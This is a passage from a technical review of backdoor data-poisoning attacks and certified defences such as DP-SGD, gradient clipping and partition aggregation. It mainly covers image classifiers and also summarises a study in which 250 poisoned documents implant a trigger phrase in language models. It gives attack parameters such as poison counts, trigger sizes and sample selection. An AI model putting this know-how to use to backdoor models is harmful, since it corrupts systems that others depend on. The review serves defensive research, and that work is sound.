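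Whether the clean originals stay in the training set also matters. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, triggered copies replace clean images in the target class, while the originals stay in their own classes, as in BadNets. Abad and colleagues replaced the originals with the poisoned versions. The network then needs the trigger less, since it could memorise the handwriting of an odd-looking 7 labelled as a 1. This may partly explain why their small patches did so badly, though they didn't test it.

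An attacker may also gain by choosing which images to poison. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* favours images close to the boundary between two classes. The figures in the table cover only images selected this way, so they don't show how much the selection helped. Against three existing defences, the same attack succeeded 19% to 27% of the time with 50 images and 24% to 35% with 500. The proposed reason for the small gain is that a larger set has to include images farther from the boundary, which are easier to detect. Selection may therefore help more with avoiding detection than with planting the backdoor.

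Data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters images during training, is one of the ordinary techniques that can hinder a backdoor, according to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. A flip moves a patch from the right corner to the left, and a crop may remove it.

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) gives a rough idea of how moving the trigger changes the number of poisoned pictures needed. Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with captions, using a training set of three million captioned pictures. With 75 poisoned pictures, a patch in a fixed corner had a clear effect, while a patch in random positions had almost none. Above about 300, random positions worked better than a fixed one. Augmentation that moves the patch may therefore stop a small attack and strengthen a large one, although Carlini and Terzis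 moved the patch themselves and didn't test augmentation.

Larger networks are generally easier to attack. Carlini and Terzis could not backdoor a model with one million parameters. At five million the result varied from run to run, and at 30 million the attack worked every time. In Abad and colleagues' tests, VGG, which had the most neurons, was usually the most vulnerable network, and AlexNet was the most resistant. But AlexNet's last layers are about as large as VGG's, so size can't be the whole explanation. Abad and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also affects vulnerability, because the two networks apply it in different places.

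Pretrained features can help or hurt the attacker. Chen and colleagues repeated their attacks on VGG-Face, a network already trained on 2.6 million other photographs, and retrained only its last layer. With a faint cartoon of Hello Kitty as the trigger, the attack needed 1,154 poisoned photographs to pass a 90% success rate, compared with 230 in the network trained from scratch. With a random pattern, 11 photographs gave a 99.9% success rate, compared with 97.4% from 115 photographs in the network trained from scratch. A plausible reason is that the frozen layers responded strongly to the random pattern and weakly to the cartoon. If they don't respond to a trigger at all, retraining the last layer can't teach the network to use it. Abad and colleagues' attack on AlexNet had a success rate near 0% when only the last layer could change.

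Ordinary training settings also affect how many poisoned images a backdoor needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched over settings such as the learning rate, batch size and regularisation, and raised the number by a factor of three to five with a small loss of accuracy. A private network and an ordinary one often differ in several of these settings, so if the private one resists a few times as many poisoned images, the settings alone could be responsible.

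### Does the number or the share matter?

Experiments on the full MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share, because the two rise together. Carlini and Terzis separated them by keeping the number of poisoned images fixed and changing the amount of clean data. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 images or three million. Over that range, the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, and the average number of poisoned images in a batch of 1,024 fell from about six to 0.1. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor kept its strength in training sets of up to one million images and weakened at two and three million.

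Training lasted 30 epochs in each case, so the network trained on every poisoned image 30 times regardless of the amount of clean data. The extra clean images added steps between those repetitions but did little to undo what the network had learned about the patch.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 did not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was also similarly effective when they trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. These runs varied the amount of text without changing model size, whereas in the main comparison, larger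 models' ability to learn from fewer examples could have hidden an effect of the extra clean text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share.

The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to images, since it depends on the trigger, the model and the desired behaviour. The number of poisoned examples probably matters for images too, because Carlini and Terzis had already found this with pictures, but it is only an approximate guide. In a separate attack on single chosen pictures, they succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pictures in three million, but only 20% of the time with 15 in another collection of 15 million. Clean data can also weaken a backdoor, as happened slowly to the language-switching backdoor when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone.

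Theory helps to explain when clean data should matter. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough if it is strong enough. Their attacker picks a random direction in the space of pixel values and adds one example of length *r* in that direction, with the target label. For a linear classifier with two classes, the attack works with high probability if

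*r* > ½(*nτR* + √(*n*²*τ*²*R*² + 4/*c*)).

*n* is the number of training examples, and *R* is the length of the longest clean one. *τ* limits how closely any clean example aligns with the chosen direction, and *c* sets the weight of training errors against a penalty on large parameters. Each clean example can counteract the poisoned one by at most *τR*, so the poisoned one has to outweigh a total of up to *nτR*. For 60,000 MNIST images and a random direction, the poisoned image would have to be roughly 10,000 times as long as the longest clean image, which no real picture could be.

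If the clean data have no component in the chosen direction, *τ* is zero and the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*c*, which doesn't depend on the size of the training set. A pixel in the always-dark corner of MNIST images is such a direction, so adding clean digits doesn't weaken a bright trigger pixel there. In CIFAR-10 photographs the corners vary, and clean pictures with bright corners can weaken the trigger. The share of poisoned images should therefore matter more for a trigger that resembles something in the clean data.

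In experiments by Peinemann and colleagues, one poisoned example worked with far less strength than the formula requires. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, including against neural networks. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger added at test time was about four times as long as that image, which would take pixel values far outside the normal range. The poisoned example was also just the pattern, with no picture underneath. The result is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary photographs with a small patch an attacker needs.

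Earlier theorems, as Peinemann and colleagues summarise them, differ in whether they depend on the poisoned share of the training set. Wang and colleagues bounded the backdoor's error by a quantity that grows as that share falls. Manoj and Blum found that the number of poisoned examples that is enough to backdoor a linear classifier with unused dimensions depends on the number of dimensions and the error the attacker will accept. For 784 pixels and a 10% error, that number is in the thousands, however large the training set is. Both results give conditions under which an attack is sure to work, so they don't rule out success with far fewer images, such as the 50 in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

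## What the privacy guarantee proves about a given number of poisoned images

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can achieve with a given number of poisoned images, whatever those images look like. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved such a limit for every differentially private training procedure. The limit is strict for one or two poisoned images but weakens quickly as the number grows. At ε = 1, it can cap a backdoor's success rate at 37% when the attacker poisons five images, but it rules out almost nothing when the attacker poisons ten. More careful calculations for DP-SGD give useful limits for tens of images. A different defence, which splits the training set among many networks, gives them for several hundred on MNIST.

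### The theorem and its proof

Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the clean training set and the training procedure, but not the random numbers the procedure will use. The attacker may alter, add or delete *k* training examples in total. A function *C* gives every possible trained model a score, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. Because private training is random, the attacker tries to minimize the average score, *J*.

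Let *D*₀ be the clean training set and *D*ₖ the same set after *k* changes. If the cost is never negative and training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, then

*J*(*D*ₖ) ≥ e^(−*k*ε) · *J*(*D*₀).

The proof changes one example at a time.

1. Start with *D*₀ and its neighbour *D*₁, which differ in one example. For any cost level *a*, the models that cost more than *a* form a set of possible outcomes. By the definition of differential privacy, the probability of getting such a model from *D*₀ is at most e^ε times the probability of getting one from *D*₁.
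2. The average of a quantity that is never negative equals the area under the curve of its exceedance probabilities, *J* = ∫ Pr[*C* > *a*] d*a*, with *a* running from zero upwards. The inequality holds at every level *a*, so it also holds for the areas: *J*(*D*₀) ≤ e^ε · *J*(*D*₁).
3. The same argument applies to *D*₁ and *D*₂, and so on up to *D*ₖ. Each change contributes another factor of e^ε, so *J*(*D*₀) ≤ e^(*k*ε) · *J*(*D*ₖ). Dividing by e^(*k*ε) gives the theorem.

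This repeated multiplication, called group privacy, turns a guarantee of ε for one example into a guarantee of *k*ε for *k* examples.

An attacker must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε examples to cut the average cost to 1/τ of its original value. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 changes, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. The attacker can't reduce the average cost to exactly zero with any number of changes, unless it was already zero.

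### The ceiling on a backdoor

Ma and colleagues also proved a version for costs that are never positive, which suits backdoors better. If the cost is minus the attack success rate, it becomes

*s*ₖ ≤ e^(*k*ε) · *s*₀,

where *s*ₖ is the average attack success rate after *k* changes. Even without poisoning, a network makes some mistakes on triggered images, and a few of them happen to match the attacker's target. Suppose this gives *s*₀ = 0.25%, and let ε = 1.

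| Changed images | e^*k* × 0.25% | Best ceiling from both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| 6 | 100.9% | 76.9% |
| 7 | 274% | 91.5% |
| 8 | 745% | 96.9% |

With six poisoned images, the formula exceeds 100% and so doesn't limit the attack's success rate. The version for non-negative costs still gives a weak limit if the cost is the attack's failure rate. With five poisoned images, the attack fails at least 62.9% of the time, and a sixth can divide that rate by at most e (about 2.72). The attack therefore still fails at least 23.1% of the time and succeeds at most 76.9% of the time.

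The simple formula stays at or below 50% only if *k*ε is at most ln(200), or about 5.3. That allows up to 52 poisoned images at ε = 0.1 and 10 at ε = 0.5. Allowing 600 poisoned images, or 1% of MNIST, would require an ε of about 0.009. Abadi and colleagues' MNIST networks had already dropped to 90% accuracy at ε = 0.5.

The lower accuracy also raises the ceiling. The theorem compares private networks only with one another, so *s*₀ is the success rate for a private network trained on clean data. If that network misreads 10% of digits and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong labels, it assigns about 1.1% of triggered digits to the target label without any poisoning. At ε = 0.5, the ceiling then stays below 50% for at most 7 poisoned images instead of 10.

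These ceilings apply to an average over the triggered test images and over the randomness in training, which in DP-SGD comes from the starting parameters, the batches and the noise. An average of 37% could mean that every training run produces a network that misclassifies 37% of triggered images, or that 37% of runs produce a perfectly backdoored network and the rest produce a clean one. Someone who trains a single network may therefore get one that misclassifies every triggered image.

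The size of the training set affects ε, although it does not appear in the formula. With the same batch size, noise multiplier and number of epochs, a training set 100 times as large has a sampling rate 100 times lower and takes 100 times as many steps. Since ε is roughly proportional to *q*√*T*/σ, it falls to a tenth of its previous value. The theorem then covers ten times as many poisoned images, but they make up a tenth of their previous share of the training set.

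DP-SGD has a positive δ, which makes the ceiling higher:

*s*ₖ ≤ e^(*k*ε) · *s*₀ + δ · (e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Each changed image adds δ to the ceiling, and each later change multiplies the amount already added. With δ = 0.00001, ε = 1 and five images, the extra term is less than 0.1 percentage points. With 600 images and ε = 0.0088, it is 22 percentage points, so ε has to fall further, to about 0.008, to keep the ceiling at 50%. A positive δ also means that the theorem no longer rules out complete success.

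### Attacks on private linear models

Ma and colleagues designed attacks to see how close a real attacker could get to the bound. They attacked logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. They made these models private by adding noise to either the training objective or the finished model, so the experiments did not involve DP-SGD or its clipping.

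Their most effective attack had two stages. The first computed how the attacker would change the data if every example could be changed, with a penalty on large changes, and picked the *k* examples that changed most. The second adjusted only those examples by gradient descent, estimating the objective's average value over many random draws of the privacy noise. After each step, it scaled the examples back to the permitted size so that they would not stand out.

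One attack tried to push the classifier towards particular parameter values on an artificial dataset of 317 points at ε = 0.1. The attack's objective, which is lower when the parameters are closer to those values, averaged 3.43 when the attacker changed 10 points and 1.20 when the attacker could change all of them. Some of the remaining 1.20 is presumably due to the privacy noise, which keeps the parameters away from any exact target.

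They then used medical records of 310 patients to train a private classifier that detects abnormal vertebrae, again at ε = 0.1. The attacker wanted the classifier to label a cluster of ten abnormal cases as normal. The attack brought the average loss on the false labels below 0.69, the loss of a classifier that gives both labels equal probability. In a wine-rating task at ε = 1, changing 100 of 1,598 examples substantially reduced the loss on the attacker's goal of making a poor wine look good.

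The attacks became stronger as *k* or ε rose, as predicted, but they stayed well short of the bound. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be too loose, because it ignores how the particular model learns, or that their attacks may be too weak. Both explanations are plausible. At ε = 0.1 and *k* = 100, the bound is a reduction in cost by a factor of about 22,000, which seems far beyond what any attack on a small linear model could achieve. But the attacks on logistic regression left the labels unchanged, and none of the attacks added new examples. A backdoor attacker can usually change labels and add examples, so the gap is not strong evidence that private image classifiers are safer than the theorem implies.

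### A tighter count for Gaussian noise

The bound is certainly loose for DP-SGD, because one pair of ε and δ describes only part of the protection that Gaussian noise gives. Multiplying ε by *k* widens the gap between the bound and the actual protection.

The earlier MNIST run with ε = 1.26 shows the difference. One poisoned image could contribute at most about a quarter as much as the noise along the same direction. In the worst case, the attack succeeds when a normally distributed quantity passes a threshold, and each poisoned image moves the mean a quarter of a standard deviation closer to that threshold. A success rate of 0.25% without poisoning puts the threshold 2.81 standard deviations from the mean. Eleven poisoned images move the mean by 2.75 standard deviations, so the attack still succeeds less than half the time. With the e^(*k*ε) formula, the bound on the success rate stays below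 50% only up to four poisoned images.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Saxena, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, supports this shortcut. They observe that when the noise multiplier is large compared with the sampling rate, DP-SGD's noise behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/*q*.

Even with the tighter count, there is little hope of a useful guarantee against 600 poisoned images. To keep the bound for them below 50%, the noise multiplier in that run would have to rise from 4 to about 210. A batch holds about 600 images, so the noise in every coordinate would be about a third as large as the greatest possible sum of all their gradients. A network probably could not learn to read digits with that much noise in each of its many thousands of parameters.

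### Certificates from many private networks

A certificate gives a guarantee for one test image instead of an average. It is a number *r* such that adding or removing up to *r* training images in total cannot change the label the model predicts for that test image. Altering an existing training image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The certified accuracy at *r* is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certificate of at least *r*.

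Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, computed certificates from private training. They train hundreds of networks with the same procedure and different random numbers, and let them vote. Suppose a share *p*₁ of the networks choose the winning label and a share *p*₂ choose the runner-up. With δ = 0, *r* changes can reduce *p*₁ to no less than e^(−*r*ε)*p*₁ and raise *p*₂ to no more than e^(*r*ε)*p*₂. The winner therefore cannot change as long as

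*r* < ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2ε).

If the winner gets 95% of the vote, the runner-up gets 2% and ε = 0.1, the certificate is 19. A few hundred votes give only an estimate of the true shares, so Liu and colleagues use a lower limit for *p*₁ and an upper limit for *p*₂, with 99.9% confidence.

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained 1,000 copies of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 copies of each of two networks, a simple one and the deeper ResNet-18, on subsets of 10,000 images. They tuned the clipping norm for each experiment, to around 1 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST with σ = 3, they reported a certified accuracy of 52.21% at *r* = 80, compared with 27.23% for the best earlier method they tested.

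However, those figures rest on a faulty proof. Liu and colleagues used the probability that a batch contains at least one of the *r* changed images, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*, as the sampling rate, instead of multiplying ε by *r*. They kept σ the same, as if all the changed images in a batch could together move the sum of gradients by only *C*. Saxena and colleagues point out that *r* changed images can move it by up to *rC*. Their corrected theorem divides the noise multiplier by *r*, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

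The corrected theorem is very pessimistic because it treats every batch with any changed image as if it contained all of them. When 80 of 60,000 images are changed and each batch has 128 images, only about 1.3% of batches contain two or more changed images. The published certificates may therefore be close to the true ones, but the published proof does not establish them.

Saxena and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking how many changed images each batch may contain. They consider every split of the *r* changes into additions and removals, and compute numerically how far the two resulting distributions of trained networks can differ. They do this for all values of ε together, so the result does not depend on a single choice of ε and δ.

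They took a ResNet-18 trained on the ImageNet photograph collection and retrained it on MNIST or CIFAR-10 with σ = 3, *C* = 1 and batches of 128. After eight epochs, their method certified more test images than the corrected version of Liu and colleagues' theorem did.

The bell-curve approximation shows roughly how many changed images such certificates can cover. With these settings, one changed image moves the curve by at most 0.044 standard deviations on MNIST and 0.048 on CIFAR-10. If 1,000 networks all chose the same label, the true share of networks choosing it would be at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which corresponds to 2.46 standard deviations. The certificate would then cover about 56 changed images on MNIST and 51 on CIFAR-10, or around 0.1% of the training set. Training 5,000 networks would raise the MNIST figure only to about 68, and training 1,000 networks for 15 epochs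 instead of eight would lower it to 41.

### Splitting the training set

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtained much larger certificates on MNIST without privacy noise or clipping. The method divides the training images among many networks, so that each image affects only one. The sum of an image's pixel values determines which network gets it, so an attacker can't move an image to a different network by adding or removing others. The networks are trained separately, and their most common prediction is the final label.

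Adding or removing one training image can change at most one vote. Suppose that, out of 1,200 networks, 1,000 label a digit as a 7 and 100 label it as a 1. Each change can take one vote from 7 and give it to 1, which narrows the gap by two. After 449 such changes, 7 still leads by 551 to 549. One more would produce a tie, which goes to the lower-numbered class, 1, so the certificate is 449.

| Dataset | Networks | Average images per network | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
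|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The method works well on MNIST because a network can learn something useful from only 50 digits. On CIFAR-10, networks need far more images, so the training set is too small to train many accurate networks. With 1,000 networks, the vote is right on fewer than half the test images, so certified accuracy is below 50% for any number of changes.

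Saxena and colleagues' analysis helps explain why the certificates grow so large. If a defender picks one of *N* networks at random, *r* changes to the training data can affect the choice with probability at most *r*/*N*. In differential privacy terms, the procedure has ε = 0 and δ = *r*/*N*. Each additional poisoned image therefore takes the same small share of the vote from the defender, whereas in the formula for ε each one multiplies the attacker's chances.

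Saxena and colleagues compared DP-SGD with splitting the training data and training one network on each part, using 100, 150 and 200 parts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. A certificate can't exceed half the number of networks, so 100 parts allow at most 50 changes. Levine and Feizi's split into 1,200 parts certifies half the MNIST test images against 448 changes, about eight times what the approximation gives DP-SGD even when all 1,000 of its networks agree. DP-SGD looks better on CIFAR-10, with up to about 51 changes against a median of 9 for Levine and Feizi's method, but only the DP-SGD network was pretrained on ImageNet.

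Splitting can also reduce training time, because each network trains on a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi's 1,200 MNIST networks took about 0.33 minutes each, or under seven hours in total on one graphics processor. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) split 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, among 16 narrower networks. Training took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 for one full-width network on all the data. But a certificate from 16 networks can cover at most eight changes.

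There may be little room to improve on splitting the training set. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each image in several overlapping training sets. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), however, proposes a general limit: if even the best learner needs *n* clean examples to classify an image correctly, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. If that is right, splitting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each network learns as efficiently as possible. Larger certificates on CIFAR-10 would then have to come from networks that learn from fewer images.

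Much larger certificates are possible if an attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi let every network learn general features from all the images without labels, and divided only the labels among the networks. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 networks, this method certified half the test images against 392 wrong labels, with 89.0% accuracy. The guarantee does not apply to a standard backdoor attack, which also adds triggers to the training images.

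*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) obtains certificates without a vote, by bounding the parameter values that training could reach after any permitted change to the data. If every network within those bounds gives a test image the same label, no permitted change can alter that label. The same framework covers poisoning, differential privacy and the deletion of training data.

### Allowing for the trigger

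These certificates do not account for the trigger on the test image. Wang and Feizi note that certificates from splitting still cover backdoors if the trigger fails on networks trained without poisoned images. The same reasoning applies to DP-SGD certificates. If networks trained on clean data label a triggered 7 as a 7 with a certificate of 50, an attacker cannot change that label to a 1 by adding 50 images to the training set.

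In practice the defender has only a training set that may already contain poisoned images, but the certificate is still useful because it covers removals as well as additions. Suppose the data contain 40 added poisoned images and the label of a triggered 7 has a certificate of 50. Removing the 40 images would not change the label, so training without them would have produced the same one. If 40 poisoned images had changed the label, its certificate would be below 40. A low certificate alone does not prove an attack, since a badly written digit can have one too.

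Saxena and colleagues remove the assumption that the trigger fails on clean networks. They train with DP-SGD, add Gaussian noise to each test image before classifying it, and calculate one certificate for both defenses. It covers up to *r* changes to the training set together with any change to the test image up to a certain length, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They also combine the test noise with splitting, and derive a separate certificate for small alterations to a limited number of training images.

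How much the certificate shrinks when it also covers the trigger depends heavily on the trigger's length. On MNIST, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the test noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a trigger of length 0.2 moves the bell curve by one standard deviation. Shifts from independent sources of noise combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the certificate for 1,000 agreeing networks falls only from about 56 training changes to 51.

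The single bright pixel in BadNets has a length of 1, which moves the curve by five standard deviations. That is about twice the largest shift that can be certified when 1,000 networks agree, so there is no certificate even if the attacker changes no training images. Covering that pixel would need test noise of more than 0.4 on every pixel of the digit. The calculation must cover the most damaging possible change of length 1, so it can't use the fact that one bright pixel in an empty corner is unlikely to fool a clean network.

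## The 2019 MNIST experiment that reported near-complete protection

Certificates for DP-SGD on MNIST cover tens of poisoned images. Du and colleagues poisoned up to 3,000, and DP-SGD still kept the attack success rate below 0.5%. They called this a proof of concept because their paper is mainly about detecting anomalies. However, clipping without noise, which gives no differential privacy guarantee, worked just as well, so the experiment can't show that privacy protected the network.

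Du and colleagues used the all-to-all attack from BadNets. To poison an image of the digit *i*, they inverted four pixels in the bottom right corner and changed the label to *i* + 1, with 9 becoming 0. They did this to 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the 60,000 training images. The classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers. For DP-SGD they used a clipping norm of 1, batches of 200 images and 60 epochs. They then put the trigger on all 10,000 test images and counted how many got the shifted label.

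| Training | Success, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy | Success, 1% poisoned | Clean accuracy | Success, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.85% | 98.93% | 97.12% | 98.95% | 98.1% | 99.11% |
| Clipping only (σ = 0) | 0.23% | 97.66% | 0.35% | 97.84% | 0.3% | 97.46% |
| σ = 0.005 | 0.17% | 97.57% | 0.28% | 97.46% | 0.3% | 97.75% |
| σ = 0.01 | 0.25% | 97.51% | 0.34% | 97.4% | 0.31% | 97.55% |
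| σ = 0.05 | 0.24% | 97.42% | 0.37% | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.72% |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.25% | 97.55% | 0.28% | 97.7% | 0.39% | 97.34% |

The success rates in the lower five rows are about what a network with no backdoor would produce, so the protected networks show no sign of having learned the trigger. If a network misclassifies 2.5% of digits and its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.28% of all test images get the next digit's label by accident. The protected networks were also far from random guessing, which would have given the attacker a success rate of about 10%.

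In a second set of runs, Du and colleagues fixed σ at 0.5 and varied the clipping norm from 0.5 to 3. The success rate stayed between 0.22% and 0.48%, and clean accuracy between 96.3% and 97.5%.

### The row without noise

Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, yet it reduced the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 0.3% at the highest poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, clipping alone did better than clipping with noise at σ = 0.1 by two test images out of 10,000.

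Clipping also accounts for most of the lost accuracy. At the same poisoning rate, clean accuracy fell by 1.27 percentage points with clipping and by another 0.11 when noise at σ = 0.1 was added.

Du and colleagues concluded that a differentially private model is naturally robust to backdoor attacks, but their results support only the narrower claim that clipping each image's gradient stopped this attack on this network. The results don't show that noise is useless, because clipping had already reduced the success rate to the level of ordinary misreadings and left nothing for noise to remove. Testing noise would require an attack that survives clipping. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for studying how defences interact, mentions a separate analysis that attributes DP-SGD's benefit against poisoning to clipping alone.

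### How much privacy the noise gave

The tables list σ but not ε. With batches of 200 from 60,000 images, the sampling rate is 1/300, and 60 epochs take 18,000 steps. For δ = 0.00001, a standard accountant then gives roughly these budgets:

| σ | ε | Largest factor for one changed image, e^ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | unlimited |
| 0.1 | more than 4,000 | a number with over 1,700 digits |
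| 0.5 | about 21 | about 1.3 billion |
| 1 | about 2.7 | about 15 |

The practical guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls a privacy budget of up to 1 strong and one of up to 10 reasonable. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a later guide to private synthetic data, says that above 10 the guarantee is vacuous on its own. By that standard, every network in Du and colleagues' backdoor tables lacked a meaningful guarantee, including those trained with σ = 0.5.

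The noise was also too weak to hide the poisoned images in practice. Each training image appears in about 60 batches, so one poisoned image can push the parameters by up to 60*C* in one direction. At σ = 0.1, the noise along that direction adds up to about 13*C* over the whole run. That is too little to hide even one image that always pushed the same way at full length, and there were 300 poisoned images at the lowest poisoning rate.

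Du and colleagues could easily have tested σ = 1 here, as they used that value and larger ones elsewhere in the paper. But the attack's success rate was already at its minimum, so more noise could only have shown how much accuracy the model loses under a meaningful guarantee.

### Why the backdoor may have failed so completely

The experiment used one kind of trigger, one labelling rule and one network on MNIST. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* found that attack success varies widely with the trigger pattern, the architecture and the type of regularisation, so a different combination might have given a different result. Several plausible reasons could explain why this combination favoured the defender, but Du and colleagues didn't test them.

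The shifted labels probably helped, because they are harder to learn than a single target label. They split the poisoned images among ten different label changes, and they also make those images push the same weights in opposite directions. Triggered 6s are relabeled as 7, so they raise the trigger's weight for the score of 7, while triggered 7s are relabeled as 8, so they lower that weight. The classes are of similar size, so the two effects roughly cancel.

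*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 white square as the trigger and 0.2% of the images poisoned. The attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target label, but only 43.8% of the time when it shifted all ten labels.

Shifted labels make some other defences less effective. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on a network learning the backdoor faster than its ordinary task, but Wang and colleagues point out that this often doesn't happen when the labels are shifted. Another defence they tested, the Victim and the Beneficiary, cut the success rate to 0.7% with one target label but left it at 85.4% with ten. The difficulty of the rule may therefore have helped DP-SGD in the same way that it defeated those defences, by making the network learn the backdoor late or never.

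The rule's difficulty alone can't explain the result, because ordinary training learned the rule almost perfectly from 600 images. The difficulty may still have made the backdoor fragile enough for clipping to stop it.

The trigger was also tiny, at four pixels out of 784. When a network trains on a triggered 7 labelled as an 8, much of the gradient comes from the strokes of the 7, which the gradients from clean 7s counteract, and only a small part comes from the trigger. In ordinary training, the mislabelled image's gradient can be so large that even this small part matters. Clipping shrinks the whole gradient, including the part that would make the network learn the trigger.

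Clipping may have been unusually selective on MNIST. A network soon classifies most clean digits confidently, so their gradients become small and clipping does not change them, while the mislabelled images still have large gradients that clipping shrinks. On a harder dataset, many clean images also have large gradients, so clipping shrinks those too. This may partly explain why backdoors have survived private training on CIFAR-10.

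It's also possible that the clipped networks hadn't trained far enough to learn the backdoor. An ordinary network of this kind usually passes 97.5% accuracy on MNIST within a few epochs, perhaps before it has learned a shifted-label rule from a few hundred images. The obvious comparison is an ordinary network stopped at 97.5%, but Du and colleagues' tables don't include one. If that network also lacked the backdoor, per-example clipping would deserve much less of the credit.

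There seems to be no exact replication. The closest is *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023), which used a 4 × 4 patch and a single target class on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It found that DP-SGD weakened the backdoor, but that the attack succeeded more often as the number of poisoned images rose. This fits the idea that small triggers and shifted labels favour the defender, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which differences mattered.

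### Finding poisoned images by their loss

Du and colleagues mainly wanted to use this effect to find the poisoned images. They considered someone who controls the training but collects the data from untrusted people. This person trains a network with DP-SGD, computes each training image's loss on its recorded label, and inspects the images with the highest losses. A network that hasn't learned the backdoor still classifies a triggered 7 as a 7, so the recorded label 8 gives a high loss. The trainer could then delete the suspicious images and train an ordinary network on the rest, which would avoid most of the accuracy loss from DP-SGD.

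They scored the ranking in two ways. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image has a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high only if most of the images at the top of the list are poisoned. AUPR is more useful here because, with 600 poisoned images among 59,400 clean ones, a threshold that flags 5% of the clean images produces 2,970 false alarms.

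| Training | AUPR, 0.5% poisoned | AUPR, 1% poisoned | AUPR, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.01% | 27.02% | 14.85% |
| Clipping only (σ = 0) | 91.22% | 92.11% | 95.33% |
| σ = 0.005 | 92.64% | 94.04% | 94.76% |
| σ = 0.01 | 92.24% | 94.03% | 93.4% |
| σ = 0.05 | 90.76% | 95.11% | 95.09% |
| σ = 0.1 | 92.16% | 94.85% | 95.33% |

Detection after ordinary training gets worse as the attacker adds more poisoned images, because the network learns the backdoor and its loss on those images falls. AUROC fell from 99.26% at the lowest poisoning rate to 78.88% at the highest. With clipping, AUROC stayed above 99.7% in every row of the table.

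Most of the improvement again came from clipping. Du and colleagues observe that higher poisoning rates need more noise for the best detection, but the evidence for this trend is weak. Although the σ that gave the highest AUPR rose with the poisoning rate, from 0.005 to 0.05 to 0.1, noise never added more than three points over clipping alone, and at a poisoning rate of 5% the best noisy network only tied with it.

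An earlier experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence that adding noise helps. Du and colleagues mixed images of letters into the MNIST digits and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. Letters should stand out because the network reconstructs them badly.

When 5% of the training images were letters, ordinary training gave an AUPR of 84.33% and clipping alone gave 83.86%, so clipping didn't help. Adding noise raised the score to 92.23% at σ = 0.1 and 96.78% at σ = 5. When 10% were letters, the score rose from 72.16% with ordinary training to 77.8% with clipping and 97.07% at σ = 10. With only 0.1% letters, σ = 10 lowered the score from 99.92% to 90.24%, and at σ = 50 the network no longer trained properly.

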